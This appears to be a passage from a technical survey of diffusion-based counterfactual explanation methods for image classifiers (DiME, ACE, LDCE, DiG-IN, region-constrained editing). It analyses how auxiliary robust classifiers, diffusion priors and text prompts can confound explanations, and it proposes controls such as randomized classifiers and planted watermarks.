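Which view is right depends on the question, as the linear example shows. Suppose again that the spots vary among natural photographs with variance 1, and each of the 196,607 meaningless directions with variance 0.0004. A direction contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variation in score:

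- Spots: $1^2\times 1 = 1$
- All meaningless directions together: $196{,}607\times 0.01^2\times 0.0004\approx 0.008$

The spots therefore account for about 99% of the variation in score among natural photographs, even though they supply only 5% of the increase in score when an image is moved along the gradient. They explain why this classifier scores one photograph higher than another, although the smallest pixel change that alters its output is noise.

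People who ask for an explanation usually want to know about photographs, so for them noise is at most part of the answer, though it can be a large part. If each meaningless direction had variance 0.04 instead, these directions would account for 44% of the variation among photographs. Even when an explanation should show visible features, another classifier shouldn't necessarily choose them. In the linear example, an auxiliary classifier that responds to the leaf gives the wrong answer to both questions.

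### Hidden units

Cone projection also needs an output that both classifiers share. Any two ImageNet classifiers have one for "weevil", but a unit in the middle of the Swin has no counterpart in a robust ResNet-50. Pairing the Swin's unit with a ResNet unit that responds to similar photographs would assume we already know what the Swin's unit detects.

Methods for visualizing hidden units therefore can't rely on a robust classifier. *DiG-IN* (2023) first measures which objects activate a unit in the training photographs. It then generates eight images of each object from a text prompt, picks the prompt whose images activate the unit most, and starts optimizing from that prompt. This avoids the need for a robust classifier, but the text-to-image model can still add features that the unit doesn't respond to.

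### Controls that could settle the matter

Randomizing the explained classifier can test whether an image depends on it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this control for heatmaps and showed that judging them by eye can favour methods whose pictures are compelling but insensitive to the model. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the same control to generated images. It edited a photograph of a junco, a small bird, while randomizing more and more of the network's layers, starting from the output. The edits first drifted toward seemingly random targets and then stopped changing the image.

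Cone projection partly fails the same kind of test with the untrained AlexNet. DVCE's edits can't fade out in the same way, because DVCE divides the combined gradient by its length, and the robust part keeps its strength whatever the explained classifier has learned.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that an explanation can pass this control just by containing random noise, since noise differs from run to run. It also shows that randomizing only the upper layers leaves parts of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a good explanation should stay partly the same. A test of diffusion guidance should therefore use the same random noise in both runs and randomize the whole network.

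An easier version would leave the explained classifier unchanged and give the two classifiers different targets, for example "leopard" for the explained classifier and "tiger" for the auxiliary one. If stripes appeared, they would almost certainly come from the auxiliary classifier.

Swapping the auxiliary classifier is informative only if the replacements differ in a known way. One could train two robust classifiers, one on the usual "granny smith" photographs and one on copies with the text removed. If text appeared in the generated images only with the first, we could not attribute it to the classifier being explained.

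Another control is to check whether the change of class also holds for a second version of the explained classifier. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) measures fidelity as the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the prediction of a retrained surrogate. This should catch noise that works on only one set of weights, but it can't detect features borrowed from an auxiliary classifier, because a clear tiger face that came from that classifier would probably change the surrogate's prediction too.

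The same paper lists a theoretical condition for fidelity, which is that the change should point almost straight across the classifier's decision boundary. Cone projection can nearly meet this condition for the wrong reason. In the linear example, the total change has a cosine of 0.87 with the direction straight across the boundary, whether the auxiliary classifier points to the spots or to the leaf.

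The most informative control is to plant a feature, because then the right answer is known in advance. Bender and colleagues use synthetic images with known underlying features for the same reason. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example of what a result could look like, in which an edit from "not smiling" to "smiling" leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque. This suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark. The study calls the edit a false counterfactual because the watermark doesn't make anyone smile, but it would correctly explain a classifier that relies on the watermark.

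A test of cone projection should add the watermark to the training data of one classifier at a time. A faithful method should make the watermark visible if only the explained classifier has learned it, but not if only the auxiliary classifier has.

The linear example suggests that cone projection would not make a watermark easier to see if only the explained classifier had learned it. When the auxiliary classifier in that example responded only to the leaf, the spots moved no further than they did without cone projection. Real classifiers may behave differently, but a flaw that only the explained classifier has is often the one its users most need to find.

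## Can the noise be filtered out without a second, robust classifier?

Several methods get visible features from an ordinary classifier's gradient by using the diffusion model, rather than an auxiliary robust classifier, to remove faint patterns. Whether this also removes the confound depends mostly on the diffusion model's inputs. Without class labels, the model can add details that usually accompany a feature, but it does not steer the image toward "leopard" on its own. If it is given a class label or a text prompt, it can add class features much as the robust classifier does in cone projection.

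### Fully denoised images

The denoised estimate is blurry early in sampling. DiME, the method in Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie's *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), avoids this blur. It adds noise to a photograph up to step 60 of 200. At each guided step from there, it runs the sampler all the way to a clean image and computes the classifier's gradient on that image. The first run takes 60 denoising steps, the next takes 59, and so on. The total is 1,830, close to the paper's figure of about 1,800 network evaluations per image.

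Passing the gradient back through so many steps would need too much memory. DiME instead assumes that the clean image $\tilde x_0$ and the noisy image $x_t$ are related by the noising formula with fixed noise, which gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\tilde x_0}L$$

where $L$ is the loss that guidance reduces. So the gradient skips the diffusion network, although Farid and colleagues describe DiME as backpropagating through the whole process. The shortcut multiplies every direction by the same factor, so faint meaningless directions keep their full share of each guidance step. Any filtering has to happen afterwards, when the sampler denoises the altered image.

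On CelebA faces, DiME reached a target accuracy of 97.6% for "smile" and 98.9% for "young", trying up to three guidance strengths per image. In a smaller comparison, Jeanneret and colleagues varied the image used to compute the gradient. Target accuracy was 8.6% without guidance, 19.7% with the noisy image, 70.0% with the original photograph at every step, and 97.9% with the fully denoised image.

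Clean inputs therefore fix the noise mismatch. The comparison is weak evidence about adversarial noise, because faint adversarial patterns would also raise target accuracy. DiME's diffusion model learned from the same collection of faces but without their labels, so the direction toward "smile" has to come from the classifier being explained.

### Attacking the classifier through a filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, put the diffusion model in front of the classifier. Their method, ACE, defines a filter $F_\tau$ that adds a little noise to an image and then denoises it. It attacks the filter and the classifier together, searching for an image $x'$ that minimizes

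$$L\big(F_\tau(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x)$$

Here $y'$ is the target class, $x$ is the original photograph and $d$ is a distance. The search uses 50 steps of projected gradient descent. Unlike in DiME, the gradient passes back through the filter.

For faces, the filter covers 5 of 50 diffusion steps. On a common noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_t$ is then about 0.9. If natural images have variance $v$ along some direction, an ideal filter at this level multiplies a change in that direction by

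$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t v}{\bar\alpha_t v+1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

In the linear ladybug example, this is 0.9 for the spots and 0.0036 for each meaningless direction. The meaningless directions would supply only about 0.03% of the score gained by a small step, compared with 95% without the filter. A real diffusion network filters less reliably, especially on adversarial patterns selected to get through it.

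In a second stage, ACE restores the parts of the photograph that didn't need to change. It keeps the changes only where the new image differs most from the original, and the diffusion model blends them into the untouched surroundings. Both stages together take about 500 network evaluations, so ACE is 3.6 times as fast as DiME. ACE reached the target class for at least 95% of images in the face and traffic-scene experiments. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, with an ordinary ResNet-50, target accuracy ranged from 47% to 97% depending on the pair and the distance used.

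ACE also provides evidence of what a diffusion model adds without class labels. Correlation Difference, a measure Jeanneret and colleagues had introduced earlier, compares how face attributes change together in the counterfactual images with how they are correlated in the dataset. Lower values mean closer agreement. For edits to "smile", ACE's first-stage images scored 3.05. Running them through the diffusion filter again, with no further input from the classifier, lowered the score to 1.68. For "age", it fell from 3.17 to 2.66.

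Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model captures dependencies between attributes. These dependencies make the faces more coherent, but the diffusion model can also change an attribute because it usually goes with smiling, whether or not the classifier uses it. ACE has no second classifier to confound its images, but its diffusion model still adds features of its own.

### A filter based on the implicit classifier

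Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations (LDCE), by Farid and colleagues, works in the compressed space of an autoencoder. When they followed the classifier's gradient in this space without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible, adversarial changes, so compression alone wasn't enough to filter out the noise.

LDCE adds a filter that compares two estimates of the same thing. One is the explained classifier's gradient for the target class. The other is the gradient of the diffusion model's implicit classifier. At each position $i$ in the compressed image, let $g_i$ be the classifier's part and $h_i$ the implicit classifier's part. LDCE then uses

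$$\tilde g_i=\begin{cases} g_i & \text{if the angle between } g_i \text{ and } h_i \text{ is at most } \gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\gamma$ between 45° and 55°, depending on the dataset. It divides the result by its total length and adds it to the unconditional score, along with a term that keeps the image close to the photograph.

The main argument for LDCE over cone projection is that LDCE never adds the implicit classifier's gradient to the image directly. Only parts of the explained classifier's own gradient push the image toward the target class. But the diffusion model determines which parts are kept, and that selection can carry a lot of information.

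Suppose the explained classifier is useless and its gradient is random. In Stable Diffusion's compressed space, each position holds four numbers. A random direction in four dimensions lies within 50° of a given direction with probability

$$\frac{\gamma-\sin\gamma\cos\gamma}{\pi}\approx 0.12$$

with $\gamma$ in radians. About 12% of the positions survive, and at all of them the random gradient happens to point roughly where the implicit classifier points. If the implicit classifier's gradient is equally strong everywhere, the filtered gradient has a cosine of about 0.26 with it. This is about half the cosine of 0.5 that cone projection gives the robust gradient when the two classifiers' gradients are perpendicular.

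Dividing by the total length then brings the surviving pieces back to full strength. LDCE takes about 96 guided steps on ImageNet. If the implicit classifier's gradient stayed the same throughout, these pieces would add up to about 25 units in its direction, while the rest would mostly cancel, leaving about 9. This calculation shows that a filter which only deletes can still add class features, so LDCE could in principle draw a leopard with an untrained classifier. Real gradients are less regular than the calculation assumes, and Farid and colleagues didn't test an untrained classifier in their 2023 paper.

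"Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations" tests its method, LDCE, without the filter. The table shows results for about 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an ordinary ResNet-50. DVCE used cone projection. Split FID compares edited photographs with a separate set of real ones, so an edit's resemblance to its own original doesn't improve the score.

| Method | FID | Split FID | Target accuracy (%) |
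|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 23.9 | 29.0 | 84.0 |
| LDCE without filter | 21.7 | 27.1 | 98.4 |
| LDCE, class labels | 14.0 | 19.3 | 83.1 |
| LDCE, text prompts | 21.0 | 26.5 | 84.4 |

With class labels, the filter makes the images more realistic but lowers target accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The images that no longer reach the target class must have depended on parts of the gradient that the implicit classifier didn't share. Some of these parts were probably faint patterns, and others may have been features that only the explained classifier associates with the class. If the explained classifier has learned to rely on a watermark and the diffusion model hasn't, nothing in the implicit classifier's gradient would make the filter keep the watermark.

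LDCE is also faster than competing methods. On one graphics card, it took 156 seconds for four images with text prompts, while DVCE took 210 seconds for four and ACE took 184 seconds for one. LDCE doesn't need an auxiliary classifier trained on similar data, which makes it easier to apply to new datasets. However, Farid and colleagues acknowledge that social biases in the diffusion model may appear in the images and mislead people about the classifier.

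### Optimizing the diffusion model's inputs

*DiG-IN*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, changes the sampler's inputs, whereas the methods so far change the image during sampling. It uses Stable Diffusion with a sampling rule that adds no fresh noise, so the inputs fully determine the finished image. These inputs are the starting noise and, for each step, two sets of text vectors, one for the prompt and one for an empty prompt. The method generates an image, computes the classifier's score, passes the gradient back through the entire sampling process and adjusts the inputs.

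The classifier's gradient can be very noisy and still work here, because the generator limits how the image can respond. Write the image as $x=G(w)$, where $w$ contains all the inputs, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $G$. If $g$ is the classifier's gradient on the image, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the inputs by $\eta J^\top g$ and therefore changes the image by about

$$\Delta x\approx \eta\,JJ^\top g$$

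The image doesn't move in a direction that the generator can't produce, however strongly the classifier responds to it. If the generator were linear with standard Gaussian inputs, $JJ^\top$ would be the covariance matrix of its images. The image would then move along each independent direction in proportion to that direction's weight times its natural variance. In the ladybug example, the spots have variance 1 and each meaningless direction has variance 0.0004, so the spots would account for about 99% of the score gained by a small step, compared with 5% when the image follows the gradient directly.

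The same formula shows how the prior can mislead. Suppose that spots and leaves have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances in the generator's images. The leaves then change 0.8 times as much as the spots, even though the explained classifier gives leaves no weight. This happens without an auxiliary classifier, because the generator is correctly reproducing a real pattern in photographs, but a viewer could easily conclude that the explained classifier uses leaves.

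A real generator has enough freedom to produce some adversarial patterns. For a 512 by 512 image, the starting noise alone contains more than 16,000 numbers. *DiG-IN* therefore takes 16 random crops of the image, adds a little noise to each, and averages the classifier's loss over them. In an example with a house finch, the gradient without these changes was very noisy and not located on the bird, while the averaged gradient was located on it. The researchers also argue that putting a denoising model in front of an ordinary classifier makes the combination somewhat robust, much as ACE's filter does.

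To make a counterfactual image, the method first finds inputs that reproduce the photograph. It then replaces the original class name in the prompt with the target class, so "an image of a dog at the beach" might become "an image of a cat at the beach". Optimization starts from there and runs for 20 steps, each with 20 denoising steps, while a penalty keeps the background close to the original.

In a user study reported in *DiG-IN*, participants preferred DiG-IN's images to DVCE's in 59.5% of cases, preferred DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They found 76.0% of DiG-IN's images realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, and saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3% of DiG-IN's images, compared with 63.7% of DVCE's.

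These numbers can't show that the features came from the classifier, because the prompt already names the target class and Stable Diffusion can draw a cat before the classifier has any influence. The optimization does affect the score. When the researchers edited a Walker hound into a redbone, another breed of dog, confidence was 0.00 after the text edit alone and 0.99 after optimization. Images for four classifiers also differed visibly in their examples. But the features already present after the text edit aren't evidence about the classifiers.

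The method is more useful for visualizing single neurons, because nobody can write a prompt for what an unknown neuron detects. The researchers maximized the activations of four neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, all of which respond to some kind of water. Each neuron's average activation on its own images was between 12.7 and 18.2, while none of the other three averaged more than 2.7 on those images. The text-to-image model still influences the scene, but the low activations of the other neurons suggest that the images show something specific to each neuron, not only water in general.

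The same tool can compare two classifiers by maximizing the class probability under one minus the probability under the other. When the two were an adversarially trained vision transformer and an ordinary one, the images kept the object's shape but gained smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. For one cabbage, the robust classifier's confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.82 while the ordinary one's fell from 0.95 to 0.00. This agrees with earlier findings that robust classifiers rely more on shape than on texture. Cone projection therefore calls for caution, because a robust helper classifier with this bias could make an ordinary classifier appear to rely on shape more than it does.

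### Limiting where the image can change

A filter can also work by location. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, use a heatmap to find the region that matters most for the original class, then set the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else in Stable Diffusion's compressed space. They prove that the pruned gradient stays less than 90° from the full one. This follows from deleting entries, because the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is then the pruned gradient's length divided by the full gradient's length. If a quarter of the squared length remains, the angle is 60°.

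Pruning by location doesn't separate visible features from faint patterns inside the region. Luu and colleagues argue that it helps indirectly, because the classifier's prediction is harder to change through a smaller region, so the search has to change that region more. They avoid robust classifiers because these could hide what the classifier being explained contributes. But their diffusion model takes a text prompt naming the target class, which could hide that contribution in much the same way.

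*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a model without class prompts, trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. The model starts from the photograph with a region masked out instead of from pure noise. The classifier guides what goes into the region, and everything outside stays the same. By default, the region is the 10% to 30% of the image that a heatmap of the explained classifier ranks as most important.

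They reduced the noise in the gradient step by step and measured FID on about 2,000 images:

- The classifier's gradient on the partly noisy image gave an FID of 46.4.
- Using the denoised estimate lowered it to 27.5.
- Adam, which *GradCheck* also used to stabilize guidance, lowered it to 23.1.
- Dividing every gradient by the length of the first one lowered it to 20.2.
- Starting partway through, so that some of the original content remained, lowered it to 16.1.

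The table compares the methods on three pairs of ImageNet classes, with edits in both directions. Each cell lists FID, then target accuracy.

| Method | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, Euclidean distance | 67.7 / 81% | 74.1 / 95% | 107.3 / 97% |
| LDCE, class labels | 84.2 / 88% | 71.0 / 100% | 102.7 / 99% |
| DVCE, run by Sobieski and colleagues | 33.1 / 58% | 46.9 / 99% | 46.6 / 99% |
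| DVCE, run by Luu and colleagues | 124.9 / 83% | 122.3 / 100% | 163.2 / 100% |
| Pruned gradient, ResNet-50 | 63.1 / 99% | 47.0 / 100% | 44.3 / 100% |
| Region constraint, 10% of image | 8.0 / 95% | 17.2 / 100% | 23.0 / 100% |

The two sets of DVCE results differ so much that comparisons between papers are of little use. Luu and colleagues used DVCE to explain a Swin transformer, but used their own method to explain a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The region constraint also has an advantage in FID because it leaves 90% of each photograph untouched. A split FID only partly corrects for this, since an unchanged zebra still resembles the real zebras in the other half of the data.

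The constraint does support a stronger conclusion about location. If only a bird's head has changed, something about the head must have changed the classifier's answer. In one example, Sobieski and colleagues got the classifier to label a cat as a tiger by adding a tiger's colouring to either the paws or the snout. An unconstrained edit would not show whether either change was enough by itself.

But that "something" could still be a faint pattern. In another test, irregular masks assigned to photographs at random replaced the heatmap regions. Target accuracy remained between 88% and 100%, although these masks often missed the pixels most important to the classifier. The paper also reports that the method may often leave large portions of such a region unchanged, which improves its realism scores. If an edit changes the classifier's label from zebra to horse but leaves much of an arbitrary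 region unchanged, adversarial noise is a plausible explanation. An independent oracle could help check this.

The region constraint therefore avoids a second source of class evidence, but it may let more noise through. Text-conditioned methods produce pictures that show the target class more reliably, but this is partly because the diffusion model can generate that class without the classifier.

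### Robust features as a measure of distance

Perceptual geodesics, an approach presented at ICLR 2026, still uses robust features, but to measure how large a change to an image is rather than to push the image toward a class. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a chosen measure of distance, and here the robust features define that measure.

A simplified version shows why this is less of a confound than cone projection. Let the squared size of a small change $d$ be $d^\top M d$, where $M=J_h^\top J_h$ and $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the robust features. If the explained classifier's score is linear with weights $w$, and $M$ has an inverse, the smallest change that raises the score by a given amount points along

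$$d\propto M^{-1}w$$

If the robust features treat the spots and the leaf independently, the leaf has weight zero and doesn't move. With cone projection, a robust gradient that pointed at the leaf moved the leaf further than it moved the spots. The distance can still favour some features over others, because the image changes most where a change adds least to the distance. The distance can also move the leaf if the robust features link it to the spots.

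Measuring distance in robust features alone wouldn't keep out adversarial noise. These features respond very little to faint patterns, so adding such patterns would barely increase the distance, and the search would favour them. The search therefore needs a generative model to restrict it to natural images, and that model reintroduces the problem of correlated features.

### Tests on classifiers with known flaws

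None of the main experiments with DiME, ACE, LDCE, DiG-IN or the two region-based methods replaces the explained classifier with an untrained one. This test would be most informative for the methods that use class labels or text prompts, because their diffusion models could produce the target class without the classifier's guidance.

*DiG-IN* comes closest to a test with a known answer, because it examined neurons that people had previously labelled as spurious. One is associated with the class "fiddler crab" but responds to sand. Editing real photographs of crabs to maximize the neuron's activation added sand, and editing them to minimize it removed sand, with little change to the crab. Minimizing it also reduced the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.04 in one photograph and from 0.86 to 0.16 in another. The visible changes match the earlier label, but the drop in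 confidence is harder to interpret. The neuron feeds directly into the class score, so lowering its activation would lower the score whether the edit had changed the sand or a faint pattern.

Real photographs provide a cleaner check. When *DiG-IN* searched for images on which a CLIP classifier and a ConvNeXt disagreed, CLIP confidently labelled a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". CLIP matches images to text, so it had probably combined the words of the class name. It made the same mistake on photographs from the internet, with confidences of 0.94 and 0.99. LDCE's images suggested that a ResNet-50 would mistake painted wooden spoons for maracas, so Farid and colleagues collected photographs of such spoons. The ResNet-50 misclassified 74% of them, and retraining its last layer on half of the photographs reduced the error rate on the other half by 32%.

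ACE's images suggested that a face classifier associated high cheekbones with smiling. But a diffusion model might add high cheekbones by itself, since they are strongly correlated with smiling in the dataset. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore photographed people, and found that the classifier labeled someone with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't. Red make-up on the cheeks made the classifier more confident. In a separate test, a frown changed the classifier's prediction from "young" to "old". These are only a few photographs, but they were made without a diffusion model or a robust classifier.

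Jeanneret and colleagues are sceptical of tests that use deliberately biased classifiers. They argue that success on earlier tests reveals little, because two attributes, such as smiling and gender, occurred together in every training image, whereas real attributes are correlated to different degrees and in larger groups. But their alternative, Correlation Difference, gives good scores to images that match the dataset's correlations even if the classifier doesn't use them. Tests with planted flaws could instead use weaker correlations. For example, a watermark could be added to 60%, 80% or 95% of one class's training photographs, and a faithful method should make it more visible for the classifiers that rely on it more.
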